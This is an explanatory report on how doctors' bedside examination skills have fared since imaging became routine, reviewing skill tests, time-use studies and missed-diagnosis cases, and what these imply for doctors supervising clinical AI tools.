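# Physical examination skills after the spread of imaging, and what they imply for oversight of clinical AI

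## Background on the bedside examination, imaging and clinical AI

In a physical examination, a doctor checks the patient's body for signs of disease using eyes, hands, ears and a few simple instruments. Since the 1950s, scans and laboratory tests have taken over much of this diagnostic work, and many doctors believe the profession has become worse at examining patients as a result. Clinical AI, which is software that reads medical images or suggests diagnoses, now raises a similar worry about the skills it assists. One difference is that hospitals and regulators generally expect doctors to keep checking the software's output, so doctors may still need the skills that the software makes it easy to stop practising.

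### The examination and what doctors inferred from it

The physical examination has four parts: inspection (looking), palpation (feeling), percussion (tapping the body and judging the sound) and auscultation (listening, usually through a stethoscope). Doctors have used the first two since antiquity, but the others are more recent. Mangione (2017) recounts in *When the tail wags the dog* that the Austrian physician Leopold Auenbrugger devised percussion within the past 250 years or so, and that the Breton physician René Laennec invented the stethoscope about two centuries ago. Tapping sounds hollow over air-filled lung and dull over fluid, so a doctor can find fluid in the chest without opening it. Laennec wrote that before Auenbrugger, practitioners misdiagnosed half of all acute cases of pneumonia and pleurisy (inflammation of the lining of the lungs). An English reviewer quoted him in *Dr.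 Forbes's New Translation of the Second Edition of Laennec on Auscultation* and complained that hospitals in England still hardly used percussion.

In the 1960s, doctors had to work out much of what was wrong with a patient's heart from such signs. One common problem was mitral stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the two left chambers of the heart. Surgeons could widen the valve, but the operation suited only patients whose valve did not also leak much. According to *The Miracle of Echocardiography* (Parisi, 1997), doctors overestimated a trivial leak in some patients and in others failed to notice that the leak was the main problem. When a patient arrived gasping, with a heart rate of 160 or more, nobody could hear the characteristic murmur. Fluid around the heart was even harder to diagnose. A globular shadow on the chest X-ray raised suspicion, but confirmation required either a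 catheter study with contrast dye or a needle, which could pierce the heart or tear a coronary artery.

Parisi gave this rather bleak account of the earlier period in a lecture honouring a pioneer of heart ultrasound. DeMaria (2024), in *What Ever Happened to the Physical Examination?*, remembers the same years more favourably. He writes that cardiologists could usually predict from the examination how severe a narrowed aortic valve would prove when they measured it with a catheter. Neither Parisi nor DeMaria gives figures.

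Other specialties relied on similar inference. *Neuronavigation. Principles. Surgical technique* notes that early in the twentieth century, doctors located brain lesions almost wholly from neurological symptoms. Weakness of the right arm together with loss of speech, for instance, points to the left side of the brain. Obstetricians estimated a baby's weight by feeling and measuring the mother's abdomen, and dated pregnancies with a tape measure. The historical overview in *In Primiparous Women at Term, a Symphysial Fundal Height of 36 cm* describes a rule McDonald proposed in 1906, which divides the height of the uterus in centimetres by 3.5 to get the length of the pregnancy in lunar months, so that 35 cm means ten months. McDonald called this the most exact method available, but a 2022 meta-analysis concluded that it is too inaccurate to use.

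### When imaging became routine

X-rays date from 1895, but for decades they gave doctors only flat pictures with little detail in soft tissue. Ultrasound changed this first for the heart. In 1953, in Lund, Sweden, the physician Inge Edler and the physicist Hellmuth Hertz borrowed a device that a nearby shipyard used to find flaws in metal and pointed it at their own hearts. According to *A concise history of echocardiography* (Fraser, Monaghan and colleagues, 2022), heart ultrasound, or echocardiography, entered ordinary practice in about 1970.

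Cardiologists then handed over their bedside judgements to imaging in stages. From 1965 they could see fluid around the heart without using a needle, and in the early 1970s they gained moving cross-sectional images of the chambers and valves. Around 1980 they began using Doppler ultrasound to judge the severity of a narrowed valve, the judgement that had most depended on a trained ear. Doppler measures the speed of blood through the valve, and a simplified form of Bernoulli's equation converts that speed into the pressure drop across it. The drop in millimetres of mercury is roughly four times the square of the speed in metres per second, so a speed of 4 metres per second implies a drop of about 64, which cardiologists class as severe for the aortic valve.

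For a while, doctors used the physical examination as a check on ultrasound. DeMaria recalls a consensus that a patient needed a catheter study before surgery only if the two disagreed. That practice lapsed, and he thinks the reason was that examination skills declined, not that ultrasound became more accurate.

The gynaecologist Ian Donald began studying the unborn child with ultrasound in the 1950s (Bercovich and Javitt, 2018, *Medical Imaging*). Scanning later took over the dating of pregnancies and much of the estimation of fetal size.

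Computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays taken at many angles, spread faster. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) dates the first scan of a live patient to 1 October 1971. In *Summary and Conclusions*, from a study of CT policy, the US Office of Technology Assessment counted 1,471 working scanners in May 1980, and more than 80% of American hospitals with over 500 beds had at least one. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses magnetic fields and shows soft tissue in finer detail, followed about a decade later. Denmark had its first MRI scanner in 1984 and only four more by the end of 1989, according to *Increasing incidence of childhood tumours of the central nervous system in Denmark*, but by 2003 MRI was routine.

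Much of what CT replaced was older brain tests rather than bedside examination. Schulz and colleagues list the tests it made obsolete, chief among them the pneumoencephalogram, a painful and risky procedure in which doctors put air into the fluid spaces of the brain so that these would show on an X-ray. But Nitrini (2022), in *Training of neurologists for the 21st century*, writes that imaging has also largely replaced the neurologist's examination for locating the damage in stroke, brain tumours and multiple sclerosis. Diagnosing movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease still depends on watching and testing the patient. Nitrini also describes a newer use for the examination, which is deciding whether an abnormality on a scan matters. Small bright spots and mild shrinkage are common in ageing brains, and doctors who attribute a patient's symptoms to them too readily make wrong diagnoses.

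In abdominal surgery, the radiology report may now be ready before the surgeon enters the room to examine the patient, according to *Physical Examination in Modern Surgical Practice* (Safadi and Farah, 2026). Surgeons traditionally diagnosed appendicitis by history and touch, and accepted that they would sometimes remove a healthy appendix. *Negative appendicectomy rate as a quality metric in the management of appendicitis* (Mariadason, Wang and colleagues, 2012) reports that this happened in 9.2% of emergency operations at a New York hospital between 1996 and 2000, or 15.8% on a stricter definition of a diseased appendix. *Computerized tomography scan in acute appendicitis with eventual negative appendectomy* (Chia, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reports a rate of 3.3% across 2,603 operations at a Singapore hospital from 2011 to 2015. The two hospitals differ in more than their use of CT, though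 Chia and colleagues note that other researchers have credited CT with lowering the rate.

### What clinical AI does

Three uses of AI matter most for clinical skill. The first is in colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. Clinics judge this work by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth.

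In breast screening, software scores a mammogram, or a suspicious spot on it, for the likelihood of cancer. A radiologist may see the score while reading the image, or the screening programme may use it to decide how many radiologists should read the image.

A doctor can describe a patient in text to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and the model returns possible diagnoses with reasons and further tests to consider. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to such a model did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, while the model alone did better than both groups. The model is now several generations old, but the result still bears on oversight because the doctors evidently failed to use good advice.

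These tools give the doctor different things to check. When a tool draws a box on a screen, the doctor can look again at that spot, but nothing directs the doctor to a spot the tool has missed. The doctor can inspect a chatbot's reasoning, but that reasoning depends on the findings the doctor typed in, and a doctor who has not examined the patient has fewer findings to type.

### Terms for accuracy, skill and reliance

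Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Feddock (2007), in *The Lost Art of Clinical Skills*, cites a blood test for heart failure with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 81%. Among 100 patients with heart failure, the test detects 89 and misses 11. Among 100 without it, 81 test negative and 19 get a false positive. Sensitivity and specificity can be combined into a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease.

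When a disease is rare, false alarms far outnumber true ones. If 1,000 people take a test with the same sensitivity and specificity, and ten of them are ill, about nine of the ten will test positive, but so will about 188 of the 990 healthy people. Anyone who supervises a screening tool therefore spends most of the time dismissing false alarms, and has to stay alert for the few real ones.

Writers use "deskilling" in several senses. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) start with a reduction in the skill a task requires, then extend the term to the erosion of doctors' independent reasoning. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* defines it in terms of reduced opportunities to exercise a skill, which may lead to a loss of skill but are not the same thing. In this report, deskilling means that clinicians lose a skill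 they once had through lack of independent practice. An example is an experienced endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas with the AI software off than before the clinic bought it, a pattern researchers have reported from Poland.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill in the first place, as might happen to a trainee radiologist who has only read mammograms with the computer's marks showing. Such a trainee has no earlier skill level to compare with, so researchers can detect never-skilling only by comparing the trainee with people who trained differently. Both ideas depend on unaided performance, which is how well a clinician does the task with the AI switched off, such as the endoscopist's detection rate on a day when the system is down.

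Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of one, over other available evidence. For example, a radiologist may notice a faint shadow but move on because the software has not marked it. The same radiologist might well have reported the shadow without the software, so the error need not involve any loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a 2026 position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, links the danger to passive supervision, in which operators do not have to stay actively engaged with the software and come to rely on it too much.

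Human oversight is the requirement that a person monitor an AI system and be able to disregard or override its output. For example, a cardiologist who sees that the software has traced the wrong edge of a heart chamber rejects the measurement and redraws the line by hand.

### Decline, harm and supervision

Writers on this subject often fail to separate three questions: whether doctors' skill has declined, whether the decline has harmed patients, and whether a doctor needs the skill to supervise a machine. DeMaria describes a case that shows how these questions differ. An elderly man entered hospital with low blood pressure and a heart murmur. Ultrasound indicated that his aortic valve was moderately narrowed, but a catheter study then showed that the narrowing was critical. His doctors debated at length whether the valve explained his illness. Someone suggested only at the end that the pulse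 in his neck and the spread of the murmur might have helped to settle the question.

DeMaria takes this as a sign of declining skill. It may be, but the doctors had barely described an examination, and they may have been able to do one well but not bothered. The case also does not establish harm, since the man's valve was successfully replaced. It is most interesting for what it shows about supervision. The examination could have provided independent evidence that the ultrasound figure was wrong, but a second test exposed the error instead. When a second test is available, a doctor can catch a machine's mistake without being skilled at physical examination. An endoscopist watching live video usually has no such test and must rely on what they see.

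Complaints alone are weak evidence that physical examination skills have declined, because similar complaints predate modern imaging. In 1946, before CT, MRI or heart ultrasound existed, the educator Raymond Allen warned that students were relying on laboratory reports and insisted that "it takes a man, not a machine, to understand a man." Feddock and Mangione both quote him.

Skill tests, in which doctors listen to recorded heart sounds or examine a patient whose diagnosis the researchers know, measure ability directly. Researchers can detect a decline with them only if they repeat a comparable test over time or can separate the effect of training era from that of age. The tests also miss part of the skill. Feddock describes a study in which students' scores for carrying out a full examination were unrelated, case by case, to their scores for choosing what to examine in a patient with a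 particular complaint.

Practice records and direct observation are the better source on harm because they show how often doctors examine patients and can connect an omitted examination to a missed diagnosis. However, they cannot distinguish doctors who are unable to examine from those who do not try. Autopsy studies are also hard to interpret, because hospitals perform far fewer autopsies than they once did and may choose the more puzzling deaths. Feddock reports that pathologists found previously unknown cancers in 36.5% of autopsies in 1923 and 44% in 1998, but the two groups of patients are hardly comparable, so the figures are weak evidence that diagnosis has stagnated despite new technology.

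Before-and-after studies compare doctors' unaided performance before a tool arrives with their unaided performance once they are used to it. They address decline in skill more directly than any other design here, provided the patients, staff and workload did not change over the same period. Planted-error experiments study supervision by showing doctors deliberately wrong AI output and counting how many follow it. These experiments test whether doctors catch errors, but finding out whether skill helps them do so also requires measuring each doctor's unaided performance and comparing it with how well that doctor catches the errors.

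Training trials randomly assign some clinicians to extra teaching or practice and others to none. Most test only whether the teaching improves the skill. A trial that then gave both groups faulty AI output would come closest to showing that the skill itself makes a doctor a better supervisor of AI, because the difference in skill would come from random assignment rather than from talent or seniority.

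## Tests of doctors' examination skills

Most tests of examination skill concern listening, probably because sounds are easy to record and replay. A healthy heart makes two sounds with each beat as its valves close. Disease can add a murmur, which is the rushing noise of turbulent blood, or an extra sound. One such extra sound, called the third heart sound, is a soft thud that can be an early sign of heart failure. Researchers play these sounds to doctors from a tape, computer or mannequin and ask the doctors to identify them.

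### Heart sounds

In *Cardiac auscultatory skills of internal medicine and family practice trainees*, Mangione and Nieman (1997) tested 453 residents (doctors in specialty training) and 88 medical students in the mid-Atlantic United States. Everyone listened to 12 recordings of real patients' hearts and answered a multiple-choice questionnaire. The residents recognised 20% of the sounds on average. Their median score was 2.5 out of 12 in internal medicine and 2 in family practice, and none got more than 7. The residents did not score significantly better than the students. Huffman, in *Tips from Other Journals*, adds that some residents with more training and more confidence were no more accurate. Residents who played a musical instrument did better.

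The tape was not impossibly hard, since a small group of cardiologists scored 80 to 90% on it, according to Relias Media's *Regular Rate and Rhythm, with No Murmurs, Rubs, or Gallops*, a commentary on the study.

*Competency in Cardiac Examination Skills in Medical Students, Trainees, Physicians, and Faculty* (Vukanovic-Criley and colleagues, 2006) covered a wider range of experience. Its 860 participants took a 50-question computer test that included films of real patients, so they could watch the pulse in the neck while they listened. Scores rose until the third year of medical school and then levelled off. Residents, doctors in private practice and faculty did about as well as third-year students. Only cardiology fellows (doctors training to become cardiologists) did clearly better. In *Confidential Testing of Cardiac Examination Competency in Cardiology and Noncardiology Faculty* (Vukanovic-Criley,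 Hovanesyan and colleagues, 2010), cardiologists outscored other doctors on a confidential test offered to faculty and trainees.

A much larger group of cardiologists did less well. MDedge's *Most cardiologists flunk auscultation skills test* (2015) reports that Michael Barrett tested 1,098 cardiologists who volunteered at meetings of the American College of Cardiology. On average they identified 48% of the basic murmurs, which included those of narrowed and leaking aortic and mitral valves. They scored higher, 66%, on the murmurs Barrett classed as advanced, according to HospiMedica's *Cardiologists fail to identify basic heart murmurs*. The scores evidently depend a good deal on which recordings the tester picks, so a figure such as 48% is hard to interpret on its own.

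Some recent tests use mannequins, which let the doctor move the stethoscope around the chest. *Simulation-guided auscultatory training before graduation is associated with better auscultatory skills* (Bernardi, Fabris and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 doctors in Trieste, Italy, who had just entered specialty training. All had graduated with full marks. They had three minutes to listen to each of six heart sounds and three lung sounds, and three minutes to draw the sound and write a diagnosis. They diagnosed 36% of the heart sounds correctly. Thirty-two of the 43 recognised a leaking mitral valve, but only five recognised a third heart sound.

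Bernardi and colleagues also scored the drawing and the diagnosis separately, which shows where the doctors went wrong. Twenty-one doctors correctly described the murmur of a ventricular septal defect, a hole in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers, but only two named the cause. Most of those 21 had heard the murmur well enough but did not know what it meant, and a multiple-choice test would have just marked them wrong.

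Paediatric residents did about as well in *Comparison of Cardiac Auscultation Features on Four Different Simulation Mannequins* (2023). They identified the type of murmur about half the time and the diagnosis about a third of the time. Telling murmurs apart matters particularly in children, because about half of them have a harmless murmur and the doctor has to pick out the few caused by a malformed heart.

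### Lung sounds

Doctors recognise some lung sounds far more often than others. Mangione and Nieman repeated their heart test with lung sounds in *Pulmonary auscultatory skills during training in internal medicine and family practice*. Residents recognised less than half of the sounds on average, and again did not do significantly better than students. *The coming era of a new auscultation system for analyzing respiratory sounds*, a 2022 review, reports that the residents did best on a wheeze on breathing out, which more than 80% recognised, and worst on whispered pectoriloquy, which at most 1% recognised. In whispered pectoriloquy, a patient's whisper comes through the stethoscope unusually clearly because the lung beneath has become solid. All the fellows in lung medicine recognised the wheeze, but only 5% recognised the whisper.

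The same review lists another study with a similar pattern, in which lung specialists detected 90% of wheezes and 28% of abnormal bronchial sounds, which are harsh breath sounds heard where they are normally absent. Interns, who are in their first year after medical school, detected 83% of wheezes and 13% of abnormal bronchial sounds. The average detection rate across all lung sounds therefore depends mainly on how many hard-to-detect sounds the test includes.

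Recordings have a known answer, but at the bedside two doctors may not agree on what they find. Mulrow, Dolmatch and colleagues (1986), in *Observer variability in the pulmonary examination*, had two medical students and two lung specialists, all blindfolded, examine 31 patients with abnormal lungs twice. The examiners contradicted their own earlier findings 11 to 26% of the time. Agreement between examiners, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The specialists were less consistent than the students between their two examinations, though with two people in each group this may reflect the individuals.

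Examiners did better on findings that are either present or absent, such as wheezes and crackles, than on matters of degree, such as how dull the chest sounds when tapped. When Mulrow and colleagues compared each examiner's findings with those of doctors specially trained in examining the lungs, kappa was 0.30 to 0.70 for present-or-absent findings and 0.16 to 0.43 for matters of degree.

In *Wearing surgical face mask has no significant impact on auscultation assessment* (2024), three lung specialists had the same trouble with matters of degree. They listened to 50 patients and classed the breath sounds as normal, quieter or harsh, and all three agreed in 60% of cases. They also judged whether 27 of the patients took longer than normal to breathe out, and all three agreed in only 26% of cases, close to the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

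### What recorded sounds leave out

A recorded-sound test is in some ways easier than examining a patient. The doctor does not have to decide whether to listen, where to put the stethoscope or how to position the patient. The recording is usually clear, while a ward is noisy and a sick patient's heart may be racing. The doctor also knows that the testers probably chose the recording because it contains an abnormal sound.

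In other respects the test is harder, because a doctor at the bedside knows the patient's age and symptoms, can feel the pulse, and can come back an hour later to listen again. A cardiologist who suspects a narrowed aortic valve may learn as much from a slow-rising pulse in the neck as from the murmur. The 2006 test with filmed patients gave doctors some of this information, but an audio tape gives them none. Nobody can tell from a doctor's score on such a tape whether that doctor would do better or worse with a patient.

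Recordings also make it hard to measure false positives. If every sound in a test is abnormal, a doctor who reports disease in everyone will never raise a false alarm. Mangione and Nieman partly dealt with this by calculating an adjusted score when people ticked the right answer along with similar sounds that were absent. A better solution is to test doctors on a mixed group of real patients. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2006) describes a study in which doctors listened for a third heart sound in 90 patients who were about to have a heart catheter study. It compared the doctors' findings with a computerised recording of each patient's heart sounds. The recordings showed a third heart sound in 23% of the patients, or about 21, so the doctors also had to recognise its absence in the rest.

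Tapping, feeling and testing reflexes leave no recording to replay, so testers have to watch the doctor at work. *Physical diagnosis courses* (1978) describes one elaborate test in which students examined hospital patients without access to the records and handed in their findings within 24 hours. Teams of two doctors and a minister or social worker then scored videotapes of the students' interviews with the patients.

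Scores that depend on an observer can be unreliable. In the 1987 paper *Evaluation of Physical Examination Skills*, Elliot and Hickam tested how reliably faculty judged medical students performing a general physical examination. The judgements were unreliable for 32% of the skills, and faculty agreed least about the examination of the head, neck and abdomen. A student's mark for examining an abdomen therefore depended partly on who was watching. The mark also measured technique rather than accuracy; a student can press in the right places and still miss an enlarged liver. There is thus much less evidence about how often doctors reach the right answer for the abdomen and nervous system than for the heart and lungs.

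### Training and experience

Outside the relevant specialties, scores mostly do not rise steadily with seniority, which suggests that doctors do not learn to examine patients simply by seeing more of them. Residents did no better than students in either of Mangione and Nieman's tests, and in the 2006 study the levelling off extended to faculty.

Even working in cardiology may not make junior doctors better at recognising abnormal heart sounds. Tokuda, Matayoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac auscultation skills among junior doctors*, tested 50 junior doctors in Japan on seven abnormal heart recordings. The 15 who had worked in cardiology during their training did no better than the rest. With a group that small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

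In other tests, performance improved with experience. In the UCSF study, doctors' agreement with the computerised recording rose from interns to residents to cardiology fellows to fully trained cardiologists. *Cardiac auscultation skills among medical trainees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that residents scored 1.1 points higher than medical students, and cardiology fellows 2.1 points higher, on a test where the average was 7.7. In one of the lung studies in the 2022 review, senior internal medicine doctors detected 96.7% of crackles and residents detected 59%.

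These results are mostly consistent if general clinical work does little to improve examination skills and specialist work does more. A cardiologist hears many more abnormal hearts than a family doctor, and can soon check the first impression against the ultrasound result. This may explain much of the improvement in the UCSF study, since its two most senior groups were both in cardiology.

Specialists may also differ from other doctors before they begin specialty training. Bernardi and colleagues tested doctors before that training, and the future cardiologists already scored higher. Among those with no earlier mannequin training, the future cardiologists had a median heart score of 6 out of 12, and the others had a median of 2. Students with a good ear or an interest in the heart presumably choose cardiology more often. Comparisons between cardiologists and other doctors therefore exaggerate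 the effect of the extra years of practice.

### Whether earlier doctors were better

Criley, Keiner and colleagues wrote in 2008 that numerous studies had documented a decline in cardiac examination skills from previous generations. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many experts suspected such a decline but that no study had examined it over time. Zhang and colleagues have the better case, because residents' poor results in 1997 provide no evidence about the skills of residents in 1967, who never took the test.

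Zhang and colleagues collected 11 years of results from 411 tests in which trainees at an American academic medical centre identified recorded heart sounds and murmurs. Average scores fell by 0.15 points a year, or 1.5 points over ten years, which is more than the gap between residents and students. A decline this large would be unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.003).

This is the best evidence of decline among the tests of examination skill, but medical students took about 85% of the tests, while residents took only 37 and cardiology fellows only 26. Zhang and colleagues describe the decline among residents and fellows only as possible. They found no significant change for any individual heart sound, perhaps because the numbers for each were small. The fall also came long after heart ultrasound had become routine. Ultrasound may have continued to displace the stethoscope during those years,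 but changes in the curriculum may also have played a part, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

Two of the earlier results span a longer period, but they are compatible with either a steep decline in cardiologists' skill or none. Cardiologists scored 80 to 90% on Mangione and Nieman's tape in the 1990s and 48% on Barrett's basic murmurs in 2015. However, the first group was small, the recordings were different, and Barrett's own cardiologists scored 18 percentage points higher on another set of murmurs.

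Most of the evidence that doctors were highly skilled at examination before imaging is recollection. The Relias Media commentary points out that earlier doctors' findings were seldom checked against anything. DeMaria remembers cardiologists who could predict the result of a catheter study from the bedside, and some probably could. But doctors of that period were likely to remember their generation as accurate because they rarely discovered their errors. A doctor who misjudged a murmur in 1950, for example, would often never have found out, because only surgery, a catheter or an autopsy could reveal the mistake.

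Researchers who tested doctors' examination skills had reason to doubt them. In *The clinical diagnosis of pulmonary emphysema*, Fletcher (1952) treated the bedside diagnosis of a common lung disease as something to test by experiment. Doctors had learned from chest X-rays that a patient could have advanced tuberculosis or a large tumour with no abnormal sign on examination, even when they looked again with the X-ray in hand. They had also learned that a skilled examiner could miss something a colleague noticed at once. Mulrow and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in 1986, so poor agreement on lung examination is not recent.

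Practice did give earlier doctors one advantage. Rheumatic fever, an illness that follows a throat infection and can scar the heart valves, used to be common in rich countries. It left many patients with mitral stenosis, whose murmur is among the hardest to hear. According to the Relias Media commentary, rheumatic disease had become rare by the 1990s. A student in that decade might finish medical school without hearing a case, and would probably have recognised the murmur less often than a student in 1950 even if nobody had invented ultrasound. Some of any decline in skill may therefore come from a change in patients rather than in technology.

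### Skills lost, never taught or never good

Most of the people tested were students or residents who were still learning, so their low scores are not a case of deskilling. The fall in scores that Zhang and colleagues found is not deskilling either, because each year's students were new. Later students learned less, which is closer to never-skilling.

The cardiologists Barrett tested are more likely to have lost skill, since they presumably learned the basic murmurs at some point. HospiMedica reports the conclusion that their skills had eroded, but this is based on a single test before any retraining, with no earlier scores for the same people. It is equally possible that many of them would never have scored much above 48%. Researchers would have to test doctors at the end of their training and again some years later to tell the difference, and none of these studies did.

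There is more support for the view that many doctors were never properly taught. A 1993 survey cited in the paediatric mannequin study found no structured teaching of heart auscultation in three-quarters of American internal medicine programmes and two-thirds of cardiology fellowships. Mangione and Nieman tested their residents only a few years later. In Trieste, 17 of the 43 doctors had spent a single hour with a mannequin as students. Among doctors entering internal or occupational medicine, the median total score was 10 out of 18 for those who had spent that hour and 4.5 for those who hadn't. The hour was optional, so keener students may have chosen it, and one hour some years earlier seems unlikely to explain such a large difference by itself.

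But a lack of teaching cannot be the whole explanation. Residents in Canada and England reported more auscultation teaching than residents in the United States. On a similar test of 12 recorded sounds, the Canadians averaged 26%, the Americans 22% and the British 20%. Either the extra teaching was poor or something besides teaching limited all three groups. The teaching may have been mostly explanation, with too little practice in which students listened repeatedly and someone told them whether they were right.

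The remaining possibility is that doctors were never good at physical examination because the signs are unreliable. Benbassat and Baumal (2010), in *Should Teaching of the Respiratory Physical Examination Be Restricted Only to Signs*, reviewed studies of the lung examination published between 1966 and 2009. Most of the studies reported low to fair reliability and sensitivity. If two specialists cannot agree whether a chest sounds dull, more teaching may help only a little, and earlier specialists probably disagreed too.

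This explanation fits judgements of degree, such as dullness, quiet breathing and a slightly prolonged breath out, where experienced doctors disagree about the same patient, but it does not fit the sounds on Mangione and Nieman's tape, most of which cardiologists recognised and residents did not. Residents most likely had too little practice with those sounds, so a hospital that wanted its doctors to recognise them could reasonably expect training to help. For the judgements of degree, the hospital would do better to rely on another test.

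## Records of how often patients are examined and what is missed

Skill tests measure how well doctors can examine patients when asked to, but on an ordinary working day doctors are not prompted and may go straight to the test results. To study everyday practice, researchers have followed doctors around hospitals and timed their work, tracked them with electronic badges, and surveyed them about their habits. Nearly all of these studies concern trainees in hospital medicine, mostly in the United States.

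### Time with patients

Wray, Friedland and colleagues (1986), in *Characteristics of house staff work rounds on two academic general medicine services*, watched 14 teams of residents for four days each during work rounds, when a team goes from patient to patient to manage their care. On nine of the 56 days the teams held no rounds. On the other days they visited about three-quarters of their patients and spent 4.6 minutes on each. They did some part of a physical examination on 44% of the patients, which took about a minute. Residents may have examined some of the other patients at another time of day.

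Later studies measured how much of their working time trainees spend with patients. *Assessment of Inpatient Time Allocation Among First-Year Internal Medicine Residents* (Chaiyachati, Shea and colleagues, 2019), the largest of those that used observers, covered 80 interns in six American training programmes, whom observers followed for 2,173 hours in 2016. The interns spent 13% of their time in direct contact with patients and families and 43% on the medical record. Most of the contact was conversation, and only 3% of their time, or about 40 minutes in every 24 hours, went to evaluating and managing patients, the category that presumably includes the physical examination.

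Rosen, Bertram and colleagues (2022) got almost the same figure by a different method in *Use of a Real-Time Locating System to Assess Internal Medicine Resident Location*. Forty-three interns at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore wore badges tracked by sensors in the building, and over a year they spent 13.4% of their time in patients' rooms. The badges did not record what the interns did there, and they may have spent some of that time typing.

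It is less clear how much this share has fallen. Chaiyachati and colleagues put it at 25% in the 1990s and 9 to 12% in studies from 2010 to 2012, which suggests that it halved. But they cite only one study for the 25%, and American Medical News (2013) mentions another, from 1998, in which 60 residents and interns spent 14% of their time with patients. If the 1998 figure is typical of the decade, the share hardly fell. The result also depends on the country or on how researchers define patient care, since *Time is of the essence* (Leafloor, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that residents in Ottawa spent 22% of their time on it.

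Interns spend a small share of their day with patients, so each patient gets little time. NEJM Journal Watch's *Medical Interns* (2013) describes a study by Lauren Block and colleagues in which interns spent eight minutes a day with each patient.

None of these studies predates imaging. The residents Wray and colleagues watched in the 1980s already worked with heart ultrasound and CT. MRI came later, and if American hospitals adopted it about as fast as Danish ones, it spread during the same years when time with patients may have fallen. That overlap is weak evidence that MRI caused any fall, because hospitals also changed their computers, working hours and lengths of stay in those years.

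### Who watches trainees examine

*The value of the physical examination in clinical practice* (Elder, McManus and colleagues, *Clinical Medicine*, 2017) is the source of the most quoted figure on bedside supervision. It reports an online survey of 2,684 practising clinicians in several countries. Among the trainees, 66% felt that a consultant (a senior specialist) never observed them examining a patient, and 31% felt that consultants never demonstrated an examination to them.

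The 66% applies only to the trainees, not to all 2,684 clinicians. It is also unclear whether they meant never in their careers or never in their current posts. Alberta Doctors' Digest, a Canadian medical magazine, repeats the figure as the share who "had never been observed", the stronger reading. The figure also relies on trainees' memories, and they may have forgotten times when a consultant did watch.

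Seventy per cent of doctors in the survey considered the physical examination almost always valuable when a patient arrives with an acute medical problem. Respondents rated wheezes and crackles as the most used and useful signs, and the shape of the pulse in the neck veins as the least. Doctors who care about the examination were probably more likely to answer, so the 70% may be too high.

Zaid, Ojeda and colleagues (2026) reported similar findings in *Physical Examination Practices of Internal Medicine Residents*, a much smaller survey of 70 residents at one Philadelphia programme about their outpatient clinics. Of the 59 who answered the question, 48 said that a supervisor rarely watched them examine patients. All but one examined patients who were fully clothed, and most said there was no time for patients to change into a gown.

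Supervision was already poor in the 1980s. Zaid and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which 33% of residents had never been observed examining a patient and another 45% had been observed only once. They also cite a 1987 study of university clinics in which supervising doctors examined 2% of the residents' patients. The 2017 figure may well be worse than the 1986 one, but the two surveys covered different groups in different countries, so comparing them cannot establish a decline.

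### The 208 oversights

Short examinations matter to patients only if they cause doctors to miss something. The best-known evidence that they do is a collection of 208 cases that Abraham Verghese, a Stanford physician and prominent advocate of bedside medicine, published with colleagues in 2015. They gathered the cases with an 11-question electronic survey between February and June 2011, according to the abstract on a Stanford Health Care page. In Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam*, co-author John Ioannidis says they sent surveys to 5,000 physicians and asked for first-hand stories of errors that arose from an inadequate examination.

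In 63% of the cases, nobody had done the relevant examination. In another 25%, according to Mangione's summary, a doctor had examined the patient but missed or misread a sign. Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam* divides that 25% into 14% of cases in which the doctor found the sign but misinterpreted it and 11% in which the doctor missed it or did not look for it.

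The diagnosis was late or missed in 76% of the cases and wrong in 27%, with some cases counted in both groups. The error affected treatment in about half. Relias Media's *Why We Can't Allow Physical Exam Skills to Languish* adds that some patients were unnecessarily treated or exposed to radiation or contrast dye. The overlooked findings included breast lumps, abdominal masses, heart murmurs, shingles and pregnancy. Several of these take little skill to find. Most doctors will recognise shingles if they lift the patient's shirt, so more practice with recorded murmurs would not have prevented that kind of error.

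The gap between 63% and 25% may still exaggerate how often omission is to blame. A doctor who later finds a large lump can easily tell that nobody had looked. A misheard murmur is discovered only if somebody listens again or orders an ultrasound, and even then the first doctor may assume the murmur is new.

### A case of gangrene

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes patient safety cases for doctors to learn from. Thompson and Verghese (2006) discuss one of them in *Physical Diagnosis*. A 57-year-old man came to hospital after a week of fevers, chills, breathlessness and lower back discomfort. An old gunshot wound had paralysed his legs and left him without feeling below the lower chest. He emptied his bladder with a catheter every day.

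The admitting doctor examined the patient's head, neck, chest, abdomen, skin and nerves, and wrote "deferred" for the genital examination. Blood tests showed a very high white cell count, a sign of infection, and his urine contained white cells and other signs of infection. A chest X-ray showed fluid in the lungs. The night resident concluded that the patient had heart failure and sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) from the urinary tract. The patient received antibiotics and drugs to remove the fluid.

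A new team took over in the morning, deferred the genital examination again and continued the treatment. Later that day the senior physician examined the area. The skin of the scrotum was bruised and swollen, pus was draining from a channel near the rectum, and gas in the tissue made it crackle under the fingers. The man had Fournier's gangrene, an infection that destroys the tissue around the genitals and can kill quickly. Surgeons soon cut away the dead tissue.

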